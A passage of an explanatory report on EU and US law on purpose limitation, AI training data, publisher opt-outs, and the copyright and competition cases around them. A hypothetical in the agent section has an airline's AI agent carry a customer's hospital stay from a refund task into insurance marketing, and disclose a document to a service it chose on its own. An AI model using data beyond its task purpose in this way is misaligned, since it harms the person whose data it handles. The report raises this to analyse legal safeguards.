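The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) argued for leaving the provision out because regulators had already accepted legitimate interest and a law meant to apply to every technology shouldn't single one out. The EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, also considered a special provision unnecessary (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The think tank CERRE, however, counted it among the proposal's real gains, arguing in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) that legal uncertainty had held back European developers.

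The member states announced their agreement on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a company relying on Article 88bis would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, and people could object. The privacy group noyb, by contrast, argues in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* that the article would in effect presume that the company's interest wins, and that the added safeguards only repeat existing duties. If noyb is right, the balancing test would still be required but would have very little effect on the outcome.

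Even then, a legal basis for training wouldn't by itself make training compatible with every purpose for which data was collected. Two less prominent changes could affect purpose limitation more directly.

One concerns research, which the GDPR already treats as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation has suitable safeguards. William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that the Commission wants to confirm that this compatibility is automatic, without a test under Article 6(4). Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that the regulators support this. How much the change would permit depends largely on what counts as research. Under the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the June draft, private companies can do research with commercial results, but the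 work should be independent, follow a proper method and contribute to general knowledge. An airline building its own chatbot would struggle to meet that description, though an AI company that publishes papers might argue that it does.

The other change concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. KIberblick reports that under the October text, such data wouldn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind the codes. A developer that bought coded support chats might then train on them without any purpose limitation, provided it couldn't work out who had written them. However, a chat that mentions a flight, a hospital and a date may not be very hard to trace to its writer.

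The package could also have strengthened machine-readable signals. The Commission's draft recitals, which the June document reproduces, mention "respecting technical indications embedded in a service" that limit AI development as a factor in the balancing test. The Commission also wanted websites to obey privacy choices sent automatically by browsers, somewhat like Global Privacy Control, but the member states removed that duty in October.

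Negotiations on the Digital Omnibus can begin only when Parliament has a position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects this in February. Agreement within Parliament may be difficult, because Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps there still far apart, and noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy.

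### Broad purposes and hidden uses

Critics of purpose limitation have long argued that companies evade it by wording their purposes broadly. A privacy notice that lists "providing, improving and developing our services" covers nearly anything a technology company might do. The 2013 opinion calls such wording too vague, but it remains common, which suggests that companies see little risk in ignoring the opinion. In 2016, the Dutch legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins proposed replacing the separate purpose test with a test of whether each use serves a legitimate interest.

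Regulators also rarely see what a company does with data. In the cases described above, somebody else usually noticed first:

| Case | How the use became known |
|---|---|
| Belgian mayor | The recipients saw his email |
| Digi | A hacker told the company |
| Dutch blacklist | Journalists reported on it |
| Clearview | A newspaper investigation |
| Twitter | The company disclosed it in 2019 |

These few cases don't represent all enforcement, but they are consistent with some misuse being harder to detect. People can see an election email when it arrives in their inbox. If the traveller's support chat were used for training, she would see nothing to complain about unless a model later repeated her story.

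Defenders of purpose limitation reply that fines are a poor measure of the rule, because it is supposed to work before anyone breaks it. Article 25 requires companies to design their systems so that, by default, they process only the data "necessary for each specific purpose". An engineer who wants to reuse a database then has to justify it to the legal department. Meta's internal labels for restricted data are one technical result of such demands. In a 2021 study of personalised online services, Michèle Finck and Asia Biega also rejected the claim that purpose limitation and data minimisation were obsolete, though they found both principles hard to put into practice.

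Some of this influence is visible in two cases from 2024. In June, Meta postponed its European training plans after the Irish regulator intervened, but it resumed them a year later with a new objection form. In August, X agreed in an Irish court to stop using certain Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. Neither company was fined, so a count of fines would miss both cases. Other parts of the GDPR probably contributed more to these outcomes than purpose limitation did.

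The reply is less convincing for a company that can choose its purposes freely. If the airline adds "training AI models" to its privacy notice, it no longer has to show that training on later chats is compatible with customer support. It would still need a legal basis, and it couldn't apply the new notice to old chats. But for new chats, purpose limitation would do little more than require the airline to disclose the training in advance.

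### Binding the model to a purpose

Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, and Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, think that purpose limitation applies to the wrong thing, personal data instead of trained models. A model can be more powerful than the data it was trained on, and it may fall outside the GDPR if nobody can extract personal data from it. They propose requiring anyone who trains a model to define its purpose, and allowing the model to be used only for that purpose.

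Suppose a hospital trains a model on anonymised records to detect depression from a patient's speech. An insurer could buy the model and use it to assess callers who have never been to that hospital. The former patients can't easily object, because their records are anonymous. The GDPR protects the callers when the insurer analyses their voices, but by then the model already exists, and they may not know the insurer is using it. Under Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal, the hospital couldn't sell the model for this purpose, and the insurer couldn't lawfully use it that way.

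This would close a gap that the new rule on pseudonymised data could widen. It would also be easier to check in some respects, since an insurer's use of a model may be more visible than the contents of a training set. The proposal suits medical or hiring models much better than chatbots and other general-purpose models, whose developers want them to do as many things as possible. A purpose such as "answering questions and writing text" would restrict almost nothing, while a short list of permitted tasks would forbid much of what people now use general-purpose models for.

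American regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after accusing it of misleading those users. The FTC was punishing past deception, whereas Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want a limit that applies to every model from the start.

### An agent that moves from task to task

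Purpose limitation already applies to AI agents. When the airline's support agent handles the traveller's refund, it looks up her booking, reads the doctor's letter and sends her bank details to the payment system. These actions use different data, but they all serve the refund, so the agent doesn't need a new purpose for each one.

The next morning, an employee in marketing asks the same agent to choose customers for a travel insurance offer. The agent's memory includes the traveller's hospital stay, so it puts her near the top of the list. This new purpose has only a weak link to the refund, the information is about her health, and she would hardly expect it to influence which advertising she gets. The airline would almost certainly be in breach, even if no employee knew that the agent had kept this information.

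To prevent this, the airline has to decide the purpose of each task before the agent begins, give the agent only the data the task needs, and keep the purpose attached to anything it saves. When a later task needs that information, something other than the agent should check whether the two purposes are compatible. "Doing whatever employees ask" would be too vague a purpose. An intent certificate like Zhu and Wang's could form part of the record, because it shows what somebody asked for, but someone still has to judge whether the airline may use the data that way.

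The agent may also pass the letter to another company's agent, perhaps for translation. The airline then needs a contract that limits the translation company to this task. If the agent picks a service on its own during a job, it may disclose the letter before anyone has agreed to such terms.

### Whoever decides the purpose is responsible

The GDPR places these duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. An AI agent can't be a controller, because it isn't a legal person. The airline is responsible for its support agent much as it is for its booking software. A company that only processes data on the airline's instructions is a processor and has fewer duties.

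A company's role can change with the purpose. The company that hosts the airline's chat service is a processor if it uses the messages only to run the chat. If it starts training its own model on them, it has chosen its own purpose, and the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis and is responsible to the traveller, who may never have heard of it.

A traveller has no duties under the GDPR when her assistant arranges a private trip, because the regulation exempts purely personal activities. The company running the assistant is not exempt. A newspaper whose website the assistant visits may therefore have to find out which company runs the assistant before anyone can determine whose purpose counts.

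Collection from the web raises the same issue. A crawler's operator can argue that it collected a page for training from the beginning, so its own purpose never changed. The amended *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) seems to support this view, since it refers to further processing "by or on behalf of a controller". Italy's decision against Clearview supports the opposite view, since it gave weight to the reason people had put their photos online. If the operator's view prevails, purpose limitation doesn't bind a company to the limits stated by a website it collects from, although the company still has to justify its own use.

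Regulators can enforce these duties only against a controller they can find and reach. An operator that hides behind home internet connections has the same obligations as Google, but regulators don't know whom to fine. Even a known company may have few assets in Europe to seize. After the earlier fines failed to change Clearview's behavior, the Dutch regulator said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

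## How copyright and competition law back a publisher's stated limits

EU copyright law can bind a crawler's operator to the limits a website states, even if the GDPR does not. The newspaper has rights in its court story, and a company can't train a model on the story without copying it. Since 2019, EU law has given companies a general permission to make such copies, which publishers can withdraw.

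### The permission and the reservation

Article 4 of the EU directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market covers text and data mining, or automated analysis. Article 4(1) lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose. Under Article 4(3), which W3C (2025) quotes, this permission applies only if the rightsholder hasn't "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online.

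If the newspaper hasn't reserved its rights, a chatbot company may copy the court story for mining without paying the newspaper. Once the newspaper has validly reserved them, even with a line of text that can't stop a crawler, the company infringes copyright by copying the story unless it has a licence or another exception applies.

A reservation mainly affects commercial mining, because Article 3 separately lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and publishers can't opt out of that.

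### What counts as machine-readable

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that publishes image datasets for AI training. In 2021, LAION had downloaded one of his photos from a picture agency's website to check whether the photo matched its description. The agency's terms of use forbade automated programs, but the ban was written in ordinary sentences for people to read.

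The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed his claim in September 2024 because LAION could rely on the research exception. It doubted that the general exception would also have applied. According to *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*, the court reasoned that modern AI systems can understand sentences written for humans. By that standard, almost any clear sentence on a website is machine-readable.

The Higher Regional Court dismissed the appeal on 10 December 2025 but disagreed on this point. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted* reports that the court considered natural language insufficient for the period in question, so the general exception applied as well. Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) explains that a reservation has to allow mining to run automatically, and Kneschke hadn't shown that the agency's terms did so in the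 second half of 2021. The same wording might be sufficient in 2026, since language models now process natural language much better. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Courts elsewhere also disagree. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process a reservation, but a Danish court accepted in October 2025 that a policy on a public web page could be enough, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. Neither case was about AI training. Until the higher courts settle this, the newspaper would be unwise to state its refusal only in its terms of use.

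### One use only, and copies made earlier

Article 4(3) doesn't specify whether a publisher can reserve one kind of mining and allow the rest, and the Hamburg courts didn't have to decide this. A publisher that may refuse all mining should presumably be able to refuse part of it, as it could in a licence. An all-or-nothing rule would also be awkward for search, because search engines analyse pages automatically too. But a narrow reservation leaves all other mining permitted, so if the newspaper reserves only generative training, a company can still mine its articles for other models.

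The directive is also unclear about copies made before a publisher's refusal. The Hamburg appeal court looked at whether the reservation was machine-readable when LAION downloaded the photo, which suggests that a refusal added today doesn't make a 2021 copy illegal. Article 4(2) lets a company keep its copies for as long as the mining requires. However, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the EU's Court of Justice in November that training involves making further copies. The newspaper could argue that every training run after its refusal needs new permission. The developer would answer that it may keep its lawful copy precisely so that it can continue mining it. If the developer's argument succeeded, copies crawled before a refusal would be very valuable.

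Research datasets leave another gap. In the first Hamburg judgment, published in English in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), the court held that creating a dataset to give away is non-commercial even if companies later use it commercially. A research group could therefore copy the newspaper's articles despite the reservation. A company that downloads those articles makes its own copies and needs its own permission, but the dataset might not include the newspaper's reservation. Both Hamburg courts left open how to judge later training, according to *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Nägele, Henn and colleagues, 2026).

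### Grounding and the dolphins of Lake Balaton

Szpunar's opinion is in *Like Company v. Google*, the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI. In July 2023, a Hungarian news site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary of the article, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and environmental objections. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that neither detail was in the article. The site's owner, Like Company, sued under the press publishers' right, a separate right over the online use of news publications.

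The Hungarian court also asked about training. Szpunar considers those questions hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the articles. He adds that Article 4 generally permits training unless the publisher has opted out.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises two situations in which Advocate General Szpunar thinks an answer based on a retrieved article can infringe the publisher's right. The first is when the chatbot gets the article by evading an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall. The second is when the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the article's facts. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open have implicitly consented to this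 use. Like Company's own example, a summary that included an invented pool, probably does not meet his test for infringement.

The opinion doesn't bind the Court, whose judges are still deliberating. If they follow it, European law will support "no training" much more strongly than "no AI answers". A reservation can make training illegal, but a chatbot could read the newspaper's court story against its stated wishes and report the ruling in its own words. The newspaper would have a stronger case if the chatbot had evaded a barrier, but a line in robots.txt probably doesn't count as one.

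On 19 November, Szpunar gave another non-binding opinion, on a Belgian law about payments to publishers. He wrote that when an online service reuses an article its publisher has already put online, the reuse is a separate act covered by the publisher's right. The publisher must remain able to refuse such reuse, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

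### The Code of Practice and the missing list

Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting rights reservations made under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* notes that this applies to any model offered in the EU, wherever it was trained. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

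A voluntary Code of Practice spells out what the policy should include. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European developers have signed it, and that its drafting helped prompt the IETF's work on AI preferences. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt, other machine-readable protocols that a standards organisation has adopted, and widely used ones that have been "generally agreed" in talks at EU level. If the IETF finishes its vocabulary, that promise should cover `train-ai=n`. It doesn't yet cover that signal or the shared training token.

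The European Commission is supposed to publish a list of generally agreed opt-out protocols and review it at least every two years, as CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* explains. It asked for comments in the winter of 2025–26 and planned two workshops. The first, in June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which presents the technology industry's view. In October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* reported that there was still no agreed standard and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs.

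The Disruptive Competition Project objects to all seven candidates, especially TDMRep. It argues that TDMRep adds nothing to robots.txt, and that a site could reserve its rights through TDMRep while admitting GPTBot in robots.txt. The concern about conflicting instructions is fair, because a developer wouldn't know which to follow. But TDMRep does add something, because a TDMRep reservation applies to every company that mines the site, whereas a robots.txt rule for GPTBot applies only to GPTBot. The group also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. If it did, that has made general agreement harder to reach, because those associations' members would have to implement the list.

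### "Keep off the grass" in the United States

US copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4(3). Developers usually defend training as fair use, which courts decide case by case, weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In 2025, two federal judges in California accepted this defence for training on books, while one in Delaware rejected it for a legal research tool. None of these rulings depended on a machine-readable refusal.

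The newspaper could forbid training in its terms of use, but a contract requires agreement, and a crawler can open a free article without accepting anything. In January 2024, a federal judge in California held that Meta's terms didn't bar the scraping company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. Related claims under state law can fail because federal copyright law takes precedence. Ziff Davis, which owns the news site Mashable, lost its unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI for this reason, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

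Ziff Davis also tried the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to circumvent technology that "effectively controls access" to a work. It argued that OpenAI had done so by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", as MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025) reports. A password has to be entered before a page opens, but a crawler can reach a page covered by robots.txt simply by disregarding the request, in the passage quoted by Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*

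Ziff Davis tried to revive its DMCA claim by adding details about how OpenAI understood robots.txt and had changed GPTBot's handling of it, but Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to allow the amendment. Other publishers are using the same theory, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025), and their judges don't have to agree with him. But his reasoning would apply to almost any robots.txt file. For now, an American publisher gets more legal protection from a login page than from a statement about permitted uses.

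### Refusing a company that also runs search

A right that courts enforce is still of limited use to a newspaper that loses readers by exercising it. Szpunar acknowledges that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. He nevertheless concludes that his approach leaves publishers in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news.

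In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) argues that the first point undermines the second. A publisher that blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another publisher's article. Schrepel adds that five competition authorities have examined this market since 2020 and that the opinion cites none of them. His criticism is convincing for Google but applies less to a chatbot company without a search engine, which the newspaper can block without losing its place in search results.

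The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in dealing with this. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allowed it to set rules for the company. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, issued on 3 June 2026, requires Google to let publishers keep content collected for search out of its generative AI. Google may not respond by ranking a site lower or displaying it differently in ordinary results. It must also explain how it uses publishers' content, give them figures on how users engage with that content in AI answers, and take reasonable steps to credit it accurately.

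Publishers and others had asked for more:

| Proposal | The CMA's decision |
|---|---|
| Controls for single pages and directories in search | Required |
| Controls that also cover fine-tuning | Required |
| Separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding | Not required |
| Separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode | Not required |
| Separate crawlers for search and AI | Considered, but not required |

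The CMA added fine-tuning after publishers warned that Google could otherwise fine-tune a model on articles it was no longer allowed to use for grounding.

### The June opt-out and the EU investigation

Google announced its Search Console switch for AI answers on the same day as the CMA's decision and made it available worldwide. A newspaper can use the switch and keep its ordinary search ranking, but can't yet apply it to individual pages. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA it needed nine months to build page-level controls. That would make them available in early March 2027.

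Publishers also had trouble judging whether opting out would benefit them. When the switch appeared, Google wasn't yet providing the click data they needed to decide, as Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*. A newspaper that stays in may lose visits because the AI answer satisfies the reader. If it opts out, it disappears from the part of the page that users increasingly see first, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. Keeping its ranking among the links below doesn't make up for that if few people scroll down to them.

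The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content since December 2025. In July 2026, the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. It also asked about Google's decision in May to merge its AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reported that French daily newspapers complained to their national competition authority in August. Five French publisher groups then sent the Commission evidence from the 22 July launch of AI Overviews in France. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the investigation was still open at the end of October and could lead to a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

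### One product or two

Publishers including the BBC, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*'s owner told the CMA that training, fine-tuning and grounding have different purposes, so a publisher may want to make a separate choice about each. Separate controls would also let a publisher sell each use separately. Others wanted to opt out of AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews, which they felt were too prominent to give up.

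Search companies reply that search and AI answers are becoming one product. Google has suggested that it can't feasibly separate the model behind its AI features from the one used in the rest of search. This is plausible for training, since ordinary search also depends on trained models.

The argument is much weaker for grounding, because a system can skip an article without changing the model. Google's June switch and Microsoft's page-by-page grounding preference both depend on this. Google can leave an article out of the answer even though users may well think of the links and the answer above them as one service.

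If many good newspapers opted out, users would get answers that rely on weaker sources. Publishers would say that Google could avoid this by paying them. Separate controls let a publisher refuse, but if only one newspaper opts out, Google has little reason to pay, because other outlets will have covered the same ruling. The CMA says it will bring forward further measures if they are needed for "a fair exchange of value".

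Separate crawlers would have let the newspaper block the AI crawler at its own server. With a single crawler, the newspaper has to trust Google to keep withheld articles out of its AI systems, although the CMA can demand compliance reports and use its legal powers to obtain internal evidence from Google.
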